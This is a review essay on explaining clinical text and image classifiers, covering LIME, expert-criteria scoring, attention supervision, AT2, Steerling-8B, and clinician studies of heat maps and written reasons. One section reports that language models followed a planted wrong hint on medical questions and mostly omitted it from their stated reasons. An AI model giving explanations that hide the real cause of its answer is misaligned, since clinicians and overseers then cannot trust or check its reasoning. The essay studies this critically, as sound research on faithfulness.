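In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT on 467 real discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a hospital stay was longer than the median. They explained its predictions with LIME, which scores individual words.

Many of the highest-scoring tokens across 20 summaries were uninformative, including underscores, numbers, "and", "Your" and "no". After the researchers removed such tokens, the highest-scoring ones included "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy". The shorter list looks more clinical, but without "no", a reader can't distinguish "no pain" from "pain". It also gives less information about the model. Underscores replace names and dates in these records, and longer hospital stays may leave more of them, so their high scores could accurately reflect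 what the model used.

Deleting the first one or two of each summary's ten top tokens usually lowered the model's confidence sharply, but after three or four, further deletions hardly mattered. A clinician who reads all ten would therefore give too much weight to the later ones.

Miok and colleagues also wrote an artificial note about a woman with chest pain and used LIME to mask random words in it. The model gave 86 of the 500 masked versions (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One of these began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease". LIME fits its scores to such fragments, which can distort the explanation. But the result is hard to interpret because they don't give the probability for the intact note, and chest pain was already unusual for a model trained on kidney stone patients.

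Miok and colleagues also describe LIME's scores as unstable. The instability comes from LIME's random sampling, but they did not repeat the explanations to measure how much the scores varied. LIME is a perturbation method, so their results are not direct evidence about gradient or attention maps. All of these methods are limited by scoring single words, which splits "chronic kidney disease" into three separate scores.

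### Scoring written explanations against expert criteria

A written explanation can state a threshold, a combination or an absence. *T-FIX* measures whether experts would accept the reasons in such explanations. It covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, with 100 examples each.

Havaldar and colleagues had an AI research tool use the literature to draft a list of criteria for each task. Ten experts then removed, added and revised items, leaving about 90% of the draft unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or experts may tend to accept a reasonable list they are shown.

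GPT-5-mini, a language model, splits each explanation into single claims, discards those that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction, and groups the rest under the criteria they relate to. Each group scores 1 for a complete match with its criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. A claim takes the best score of any group it belongs to, and discarded claims score 0. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims. For example, an explanation for sepsis might mention a fever, a fast heart rate, an age of 37, and visible distress, which isn't in the record. The fever and heart rate together satisfy SIRS and score 1 each, while the other two claims score 0, so the explanation scores 0.5.

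The experts suggested the grouping. An earlier version scored each claim separately, and they pointed out that a fever alone doesn't meet a criterion that requires two signs. Scoring overlap with marked words has the same weakness, because an explanation gets credit for highlighting "39.5" whether or not it connects the number with anything else.

To check the scoring, six of the paper's authors, all doctoral students in machine learning, reviewed 35 explanations. They rated the three stages 94% accurate for extracting claims, 87% for filtering and grouping them, and 92% for matching them to criteria. Agreement between annotators was lower, with kappas of 0.72, 0.40 and 0.41 respectively. The experts also reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the scores, although medicine needed extra rounds of revision.

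Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026, prompting each in four ways. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores.

| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Cosmology: properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.63–0.91 |
| Cosmology: type of exploding or variable object | 0.54–0.89 |
| Psychology: politeness | 0.64–0.90 |
| Psychology: emotion | 0.66–0.92 |
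| Medicine: safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.51–0.77 |
| Medicine: imminent cardiac arrest | 0.22–0.68 |
| Medicine: sepsis within 12 hours | 0.30–0.56 |

Asking models to reason step by step or to question themselves did not consistently help, and the scores did not consistently rise with accuracy. On sepsis, the most accurate combination of model and prompt was right 68% of the time but scored 0.40. The combination with the highest score, 0.56, was right 59% of the time.

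The exact scores depend on which model is the judge. One model's explanations of the cosmology maps averaged 0.74 with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 0.45 with a Gemini model, though the best and worst models stayed largely the same. The score is also an average over claims, so an explanation with one perfect claim scores 1 no matter what it omits.

Absences remain hard to score even in this format. One claim stated that scar tissue hid the cystic plate, a landmark that surgeons expose before cutting. It scored 0 because the criterion requires the plate to be visible, although a surgeon could well treat a hidden plate as a reason not to cut.

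Expert criteria can also contain what others would call a shortcut. One sepsis criterion includes early orders for antibiotics or blood cultures because they show that a clinician suspected infection. The researchers had used the same kinds of orders to decide which patients counted as having an infection, so this evidence partly repeats the label.

*T-FIX* measures agreement with experts, not faithfulness to the model's computation, because its filter checks claims only against the patient's data. A model could predict sepsis from the antibiotic order alone, cite the fever and heart rate in its explanation, and still receive full marks.

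## Ways to bring explanations closer to the model and to the expert

An explanation can improve by describing the model more accurately, matching the expert more closely, or both. Corrected gradient rules are meant only to describe the model more accurately, since they change how a saliency map is calculated and use no expert annotations. Other approaches train the model on human highlights, learn from the effects of removing text, redesign the model, or ask it for written reasons.

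### Training attention on human highlights

The most direct way to make an attention map agree with people is to reward agreement during training. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this with a recurrent classifier that predicts how one party in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", people had marked "respect" as the reason for a positive label. The training target A spreads the attention evenly over the marked words, and the loss penalises any departure from it:

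loss = classification loss + λ × KL(A ‖ Â)

Here Â is the model's attention, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of weights match. With a single marked word, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that word's weight. If a coder had marked "hypertension", a weight of 0.67 would give a penalty of 0.40, and a weight of 0.09 would give 2.41. When the two parties have no relation, the target gives every word the same weight, so the model learns to spread its attention evenly.

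To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and found the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words a reader would have to inspect, from highest attention weight to lowest, before reaching that word. The table gives the average counts for sentences about whether one thing helps or harms another. The second row covers only correct predictions.

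| Words to inspect before finding | Ordinary training | 100 human highlights | All human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word people marked | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| The word that influenced the model most | 8.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Both plausibility and faithfulness improved, and accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7%.

On a second dataset, of opinions in news reports, training made the attention maps more plausible but not more faithful. Crowd workers preferred the trained map in 35% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 18%, with the rest tied. Yet a reader of the trained map would have to inspect 17 words to find the most influential one. The words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with about 50% for a random ranking. Accuracy rose here too, from 62.4% to 68.7%, so improving accuracy and plausibility did not guarantee a faithful map.

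Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the highlights explains the difference. People marked fewer than two words per sentence on average in the first dataset and more than four in the second, including words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". If so, a coding model would learn better from short marks that contain only the necessary words than from long passages. But the experiment used single sentences and a small recurrent network, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often it happens in hospital notes.

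### Learning which attention heads to use

Removing text shows what influenced a model, but methods such as ContextCite have to repeat the removals for every output they explain. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use removals once, to learn how much each attention head reveals about influence. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text s as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

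The sum covers every head in every layer. aₕ(s) is the attention from head h to s while the model generates its response, and θₕ is that head's learned coefficient.

Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first gives 0.6 of its attention to the sentence with the diagnosis and 0.1 to a sentence about the patient's sister. The second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the heads ranks the sentence about the sister first, with 0.45 against 0.35 for the diagnosis. If only the first head's attention predicts how removing a sentence changes the model's output, AT2 might learn a coefficient of 2 for the first head and 0 for the second. The diagnosis would then rank first, with 1.2 against 0.2 for the sentence about the sister.

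To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid about half of the tokens at random in each of 2,000 texts, 32 times per text. They hid a token by blocking attention to it in every layer, then recorded how probable the model's original response remained. They adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of hiding tokens. After that, the coefficients stay fixed, and explaining a new response doesn't require hiding any tokens.

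The evaluation measured how far the response's probability fell when the five highest-scoring pieces were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. On news summaries and questions about texts, AT2 consistently did better than gradients and averaged attention, and about as well as fitting a separate model to the effects of many removals for each response. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model on which averaged attention performed poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

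Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Direct removal needs at least 32 runs per response for similar accuracy, so AT2 should save computing time once it has explained about 2,000 responses. Each new explanation takes less than half as long as one run, even when the program has to recompute the attention weights. It takes about an eighth as long as the backward pass that a gradient map needs.

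AT2 can also show which of a model's own intermediate reasoning steps influenced its final answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it again outperformed gradients and averaged attention on this task. In a separate test, they asked the model again with only the highest-scoring passages, and its answers improved more than with passages chosen by 32 direct removals. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, using the attention of up to 1,152 heads to predict the effect of removing a region. The method learns only from cases where the model answered correctly, although users may most need an explanation when the answer is wrong.

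These results add to the evidence that attention weights contain useful information, but finding out which weights to use required removing parts of the text. AT2 improves faithfulness as deletion tests measure it, and it shares the limits of those tests. Because it adds up the scores of separate pieces of text, it can't show that either of two mentions of diabetes would be enough. It also doesn't aim for plausibility. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish text that influenced a response from text that supports it, and a coder marks text that supports the code. If a model relies on "ACE inhibitors", a good AT2 map should highlight those words whether or not the coder would mark them.

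### Building the explanation into training

Deletion tests and the maps based on them rely on altered text that may be unlike anything the model has seen. The company Guide Labs tried to remove this problem during training. Its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents a language model with 8 billion parameters that can link what it writes to the input, to named concepts and to similar training texts. Madsen and colleagues describe the model in a technical report that the company first published in June 2026.

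They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input or an internal variable:

|actual change in the raw score − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the permitted error. If a map assigns 2.0 points of the raw score to "hypertension", removing the word should lower the raw score by about 2.0. The second condition, validity, requires the model's training to have included changes of this kind. Otherwise, the actual change may only show how the model reacts to strange input.

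Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for missing words because of its training task. An ordinary generative model learns to predict the next token from intact text, but Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore text after a random share of the tokens has been replaced with mask tokens. Its training therefore includes many texts like "The patient was ___ with severe ___", and it learns to treat a mask as a missing word. When Madsen and colleagues later trained the model to follow instructions, they masked parts of the user's text as well as the answer, so that prompts with missing words would still resemble its training data.

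This doesn't guarantee agreement. Steerling-8B scores its input with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. The usual form of that method moves all the words from the baseline together, and in the earlier example it gave each of two redundant mentions of diabetes a score of 0.5. Masking either mention alone would change nothing, so each score would be wrong by 0.5 even if the model handled masks perfectly. The blends between a mask and a word are also still artificial, because the model is trained only on one or the other. One can check a map of a particular note by masking the highlighted words and comparing the change in the model's output with the scores.

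The explanation in terms of concepts has a firmer basis. Just before the output layer, Steerling-8B splits its internal vector into three parts, and because that layer is linear, the raw score for a token y splits in the same way:

raw score = k·w + u·w + ε·w

Here w is the output layer's weight vector for y. The vector k combines named concepts, such as a medical topic or a tone of writing. The vector u combines concepts the model formed without labels, and ε is the remainder. Each concept's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its vector with w. If the three parts contribute 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the raw score is 5.0, and removing a concept's contribution at this point changes the score by exactly that amount.

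On average, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of these contributions before instruction training. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person could understand. The names seem reasonable. Eight annotators rated how well names fitted the typical words of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Names from Guide Labs' automated system averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for human-written names and 2.72 or less for deliberately wrong ones.

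The concepts must affect the model's decisions here, because the raw score passes through them. This answers an objection in a forum post about *Steerling-8B* that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect. The more serious risk is that a concept responds to more than its name suggests, which Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. For example, a concept named "hypertension" might also respond to a particular clinic's template. Its contribution to the score would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand it.

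An early failure shows why validity matters. After the main training, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal state. The text became less fluent, and some of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the addition. They attributed this to the lack of such additions in training. After further training that included them, the rating for how strongly the target concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and fluency improved.

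The table compares Steerling-8B with models of similar size before instruction training. It gives the average over seven benchmarks and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 48.2% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 64.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 65.9% |
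| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 63.7% |

The other six models date from 2023 to early 2025 and used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Their average is about 6 points higher, and four of them lead by at least 17 points on MMLU. The table alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the interpretable design. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, and report that the layer caused a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. The developer ran these tests itself, and none of the seven benchmarks measures whether an expert would accept the explanations.

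Steerling-8B makes faithful explanations easier to obtain and gives some of them readable names, but it is not yet known whether its word scores match the evidence that coders mark.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A model's written reasons are the easiest explanations to obtain and often the most plausible. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons are also faithful. They gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. Outsiders can't see inside these closed models, so the researchers could only change the questions and compare the answers.

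In the first test, the models gave up to five reasons per answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. In the second test, they added a hint such as "the correct answer is B" when B was wrong.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full question | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with one quotation removed | 90% | 78% | 84% |
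| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Accuracy before the hint test | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the removals that many stated reasons did not drive the answers, but this test is weak evidence. In one question, a baby has recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the other two clues, and the next sentence still mentions hospital stays for bacterial infections. A model could use all three clues and still give the same answer without one of them. The test also records only whether the chosen answer changed, so it misses any drop in the model's confidence.

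They also argue that removals helped more often than they harmed, which is misleading. For ChatGPT-5, the average removal corrected 31% of the 8 wrong answers, or about 2.5, and spoiled 5% of the 92 right answers, or about 4.6. The net loss of about two answers matches the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%.

The hint test is much more convincing because the researchers planted the cause themselves. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points when the hint was wrong, so the hint must have determined most of the changed answers. A search for typical phrases found no mention of the hint in the explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, but it followed the hint in 80% of cases whether or not it mentioned it. It never mentioned the hint when the hint was correct. An explanation that leaves out the hint is unfaithful even if the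 model should trust a user's hint.

A third test used a subtler cue. The researchers showed the models three solved examples whose correct answer was always B, then asked a question with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, and their accuracy did not fall. This suggests that some irrelevant cues affect written reasons less than others, although the questions may have been too easy to reveal a weak effect.

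A model trained on a lot of medical text can usually produce some support for any of five diagnoses. If a hint leads it to a wrong one, its explanation can include a real symptom from the question and a true fact about the disease, and leave out the findings that don't fit. An expert who checks each statement may find nothing false. The expert can judge whether the reasons are medically sound, but can't tell from the text what caused the answer.

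In the same study, five physicians rated the models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. All three models averaged between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5 for logical consistency. These were different questions with no planted hints, so the ratings don't show that physicians would have accepted the misleading explanations. But the models were the same, which shows that a model can score well for logic and still tend to leave causes out of its explanations.

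### The danger of optimising for agreement alone

If developers choose explanations only because experts agree with them, the explanations can hide the errors that experts most need to see. Suppose a medical coding model correctly assigns I10, the code for hypertension, to 100 notes. It relies on the word "hypertension" in 90 of them and on "ACE inhibitors" in the other 10. A perfectly faithful explanation matches the human coder's evidence in 90 notes. A program that highlights the name of the disease wherever it appears, without looking at the model, matches it in all 100. A developer who picks the explanation with the highest agreement will choose that program and lose the only evidence that the model sometimes relies on the medication instead of the diagnosis.

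Training the model's own attention can have the same result. The encoder can carry information about the drug into the vector at "hypertension" before the final attention step. The attention map then matches the coder's judgment, so the penalty falls to zero, but the model still relies on the drug. Zhong and colleagues warn that the information that decides the output can bypass the attention weights in this way. Suppose a patient takes ACE inhibitors for heart failure and the note says "no history of hypertension". The model may assign I10 while the map highlights "hypertension", which makes the error look like a misreading of the negation. Developers might then add more negated examples to the training data, and the model would still rely on the drug.

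Developers can still use expert marks to change which evidence the model relies on, as long as they measure faithfulness separately. Results on the first dataset of Zhong and colleagues suggest that this can work. After training, a reader needed about two tries to find the marked word and about two to find the most influential one, so the two were probably often the same. After training a coding model this way, developers could repeat the earlier tests, changing "hypertension" and "ACE inhibitors" separately. If the map passes these tests but still differs from the coder's marks, the developers should examine the model and the marks before they adjust the map.

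## What highlighted words do to clinical decisions

Clinicians can make wrong decisions even when highlighting faithfully reflects what the model used, and they can still save time when it doesn't. The effect depends on whether people use the highlighting to find a passage in a long note, decide whether to trust a prediction, or audit a model for faults.

### Finding, trusting and auditing

When a model suggests I10, the code for hypertension, a coder has to find the supporting text in a note that may be several pages long. If the map highlights "hypertension" and the coder reads the sentence around it, that sentence justifies the code however the model arrived at it. For this task, highlights need to fall on valid evidence, which overlap with expert marks measures, but they hardly need to be faithful to how the model produced the code.

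The danger is that readers will skip text the map does not highlight. Suppose page one of a note says "hypertension", page three says "hypertension ruled out", and only page one is highlighted. A coder who reads only the highlight will accept the wrong code. A faithful map would not help if the model had ignored page three, because it would leave that page unmarked.

Deciding whether to trust a prediction is more demanding. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 notes, and a clinician accepts a prediction only when the highlights look reasonable. The table shows the outcomes for four kinds of map.

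| Share of maps that look reasonable | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accepted predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 90% when the model is right, 90% when it is wrong | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| 90% when right, 70% when wrong | 72 | 14 | 84% |
| 90% when right, 20% when wrong | 72 | 4 | 95% |

A map of highlighted words helps clinicians only if it looks different when the model is wrong. A program that always highlights the name of the disease is therefore no help. A faithful map can help by showing that the model relied on a bad reason, such as the mention of "ACE inhibitors", but it won't expose every error. If the model misreads "no history of hypertension", a faithful map may highlight "hypertension", just as it would for a correct prediction.

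Auditors look for patterns across many predictions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that Deasy and colleagues built to predict deaths in intensive care from many recorded items, which they did not select beforehand. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Such visits do precede many deaths, but if a hospital changed its visiting arrangements, the predictions could go wrong and staff might act too late.

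Auditors need maps that are faithful to the model, because a map that highlighted plausible clinical terms when the model had relied on the priest's visit would hide the fault. But they can tolerate errors in individual maps better than a clinician at the bedside can, because they can compare thousands of maps and test a suspected item by removing it from the records. Even if they find nothing suspicious, the model may still have a fault that the maps don't show.

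### What clinicians prefer

In a survey of 32 US clinicians, nobody ranked an attention map first among four kinds of explanation. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) trained a BERT model to predict from intensive care admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital. They explained its predictions with an attention map, LIME, three similar patients from the training records, and written reasons. Each participant saw one example of each kind. About 25 were nurses and only three were physicians.

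Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Fourteen said that LIME's highlights matched their own thinking, whereas 21 complained that the attention map highlighted words with little relevance to the outcome, such as "of" and "with". Some of this was unavoidable because Hou and Wang highlighted the 30% of words with the highest attention weights, or 300 words in a 1,000-word note.

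The popularity of the written reasons isn't evidence that they were faithful, because a different model wrote them. GPT-4 received the note and the BERT model's prediction, and produced reasons for and against it. These reasons could describe the patient well, but they weren't based on the computation behind the prediction. Fifteen participants praised them as accurate, by which the researchers meant that the reasons matched what clinicians expected. Hou and Wang had also screened out examples with obvious mistakes, so the survey couldn't measure how clinicians react to bad explanations.

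Some participants talked about using highlights to find information rather than to judge the model. One said highlights save time, while written reasons suit calmer settings. Another said even the attention map prompts a quick look back to make sure nothing is missed.

Gradient maps did better in a study by Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. Their model used vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements over time to predict whether a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five artificial high-risk cases, each with three explanations:

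- Integrated gradients gave each measurement a score, with the median of 100 training cases as the baseline.
- A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to change for the patient to drop out of the highest-risk 5%.
- A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group, such as a heart rate above 92 together with three others.

Participants rated, on a scale from −2 to +2, how much they agreed with statements about each explanation. They also ranked the five measurements they considered most important and could change the ranking after each explanation.

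| | Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Integrated gradients ranked first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers make such scores the main explanation. But the differences are small, and the study does not show that the extra trust was deserved. All five patients were at high risk and no participant saw a false alarm, though a convincing explanation of one would also have raised trust.

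The good result here is hard to compare with the poor one for attention maps because the two methods were tested on different data and against different alternatives. Readers can also interpret a score on "respiratory rate" by itself, unlike a highlight on "with".

Explanations often increase users' trust and confidence. According to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave reasons and marked regions of the image. To find out whether explanations also improve decisions, researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions with the correct diagnoses and include cases where the AI is wrong.

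### Heat maps and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues published a 2023 experiment in JAMA, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of acute respiratory failure, and asked whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model rated the likelihood of each diagnosis. Malcom and Smith describe this design in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

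Each clinician judged nine cases. The Hospitalist, a trade publication, reports that 231 clinicians saw only the AI's ratings and 226 also saw explanations. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays, the image counterpart of highlighted words.

Some of the models were biased on purpose. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table combines figures from Malcom and Smith with a report by the news site Healthcare Dive.

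| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heat map | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.0 |

The heat map recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant.

The maps for the model that relied on age did reveal the problem by highlighting areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlight lay outside the lungs, guess that the model was inferring age from the bones, and discard its advice. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. An auditor who saw the same highlight on the X-rays of a hundred elderly patients would have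 spotted the pattern much more easily than a clinician with nine cases.

Heat maps added little for specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map from SmoothGrad, a gradient method. The last increase was not significant, and it could have come from looking at the scan again, since the neurosurgeons saw the three versions in sequence.

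### Lay people, physicians and skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a gradient-based heat map with written reasons. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, and *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports the same main figures from that version.

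In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of 12 skin marks and decided whether each was a melanoma or a harmless mole. For every participant, the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. All participants saw its prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw either a GradCAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V.

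| Added to the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| GradCAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heat map made almost no difference compared with the prediction alone. The written reasons made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Because ten of the twelve predictions were right, people's average accuracy still rose by 7.7 percentage points with the written reasons, compared with 4.8 with the prediction alone.

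The same habit would do harm with a less accurate AI. Compared with showing only the prediction, including the written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, people would do better without the reasons when the AI was right less than 58% of the time.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. With AI, accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points for those who saw only the prediction and by 17.7 for those who also saw written reasons, but the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy with any type of explanation.

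Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. But these physicians usually had a wrong diagnosis in mind, and replacing it with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their accuracy. Bad advice can't much lower the accuracy of someone who is right about one case in nine, so the small drop is weak evidence of resistance.

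A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because the students did the same task. The researchers counted participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Deference was more common among the students than among the physicians, and less common among people who knew more about skin disease. This measure has a similar weakness, because a physician who rejected the AI's advice but chose another wrong disease would also count as deferential.

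Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. Among physicians who received written reasons, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when its diagnosis came first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. For a medical coder, this would mean reading the note before the highlights appear, so the highlights would save much less time.

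Physicians' confidence rose significantly with only two types of explanation, the heat map and the written reasons, by about 3 points each. With written reasons, confidence was also more closely correlated with accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). The written reasons did not make physicians' answers more accurate, but they may have helped physicians judge whether those answers were right.

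### Written reasoning in radiology

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) obtained a better result with written reasoning. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

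| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The figures for the list refer to its first diagnosis, and the ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant.

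Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot and correct GPT-4's errors, which is true only in comparison with the list of five. The list seems to have made radiologists accept its first item far too readily. They shared about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or just the diagnosis. The clearer benefit of the reasoning was that they accepted correct diagnoses more often, especially when the explanation contained a mistake (94% against 81%).

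Part of the advantage also came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning group still did best. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. In those cases, accuracy was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis. The second check excludes many cases where the format could have mattered, so it doesn't refute the first, but the effect of the reasoning itself remains uncertain.

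### Why the two studies may differ

Written reasons appeared to help radiologists but not primary care physicians, though chance could account for much of this difference. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy relative to a bare prediction was +0.3 to +14.2 points for radiologists and −20.7 to +4.4 points for primary care physicians. Both intervals include a true benefit of 2 or 3 points.

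If the difference is real, it may come from how the reasons were produced. In the skin study, an image classifier made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's features as signs of melanoma. Because GPT-4V justifies whatever the classifier predicts, its text can't help the reader tell right predictions from wrong ones. In the radiology study, GPT-4 produced the reasoning before the diagnosis, so a flaw in one could show up in the other. The reasoning may still be unfaithful, since models often leave a planted hint out of their explanations, but the reader has a better chance of spotting a wrong diagnosis.

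The readers also differed. The radiologists averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience and worked within their own specialty, while the primary care physicians averaged about six and were judging skin diseases they mostly failed to recognise. The radiology cases also included a description of the patient, so a radiologist could check a statement about the patient's symptoms against the text, while the skin cases had only a photograph.

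The next table shows how little of this evidence concerns highlighted words.

| Task | Explanations | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, from notes | Attention map, LIME, similar patients, written reasons | Preference |
| Deterioration, from measurements | Integrated gradients, counterfactuals, rules | Trust, understanding, preference |
| Respiratory failure, with X-rays | Heat map on the image | Accuracy |
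| Brain scans | SmoothGrad map | Accuracy |
| Skin disease, from photographs | GradCAM map, similar images, written reasons | Accuracy |
| Radiology cases | Written reasons | Accuracy |

The four experiments that measured accuracy used maps of images or no maps, and the only study of highlights on clinical text measured people's preferences. These studies therefore don't show whether an attention or gradient map of a hospital note makes a clinician's decisions better or worse. The image results suggest the effect may be small, but text might differ because a clinician can read a highlighted phrase and check what it says, which is harder with a coloured patch on an X-ray.

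None of these experiments isolated faithfulness either, which would require keeping the prediction the same and changing only the accuracy of the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) includes a test of this kind. Clinicians chose an insulin dose first without help, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with both the suggested dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation's scores onto the wrong features without telling the clinicians. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but the same design would work for highlighted notes.

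### Can an explanation justify a single decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that it cannot, at least with current methods. Ghassemi later took part in the skin study.

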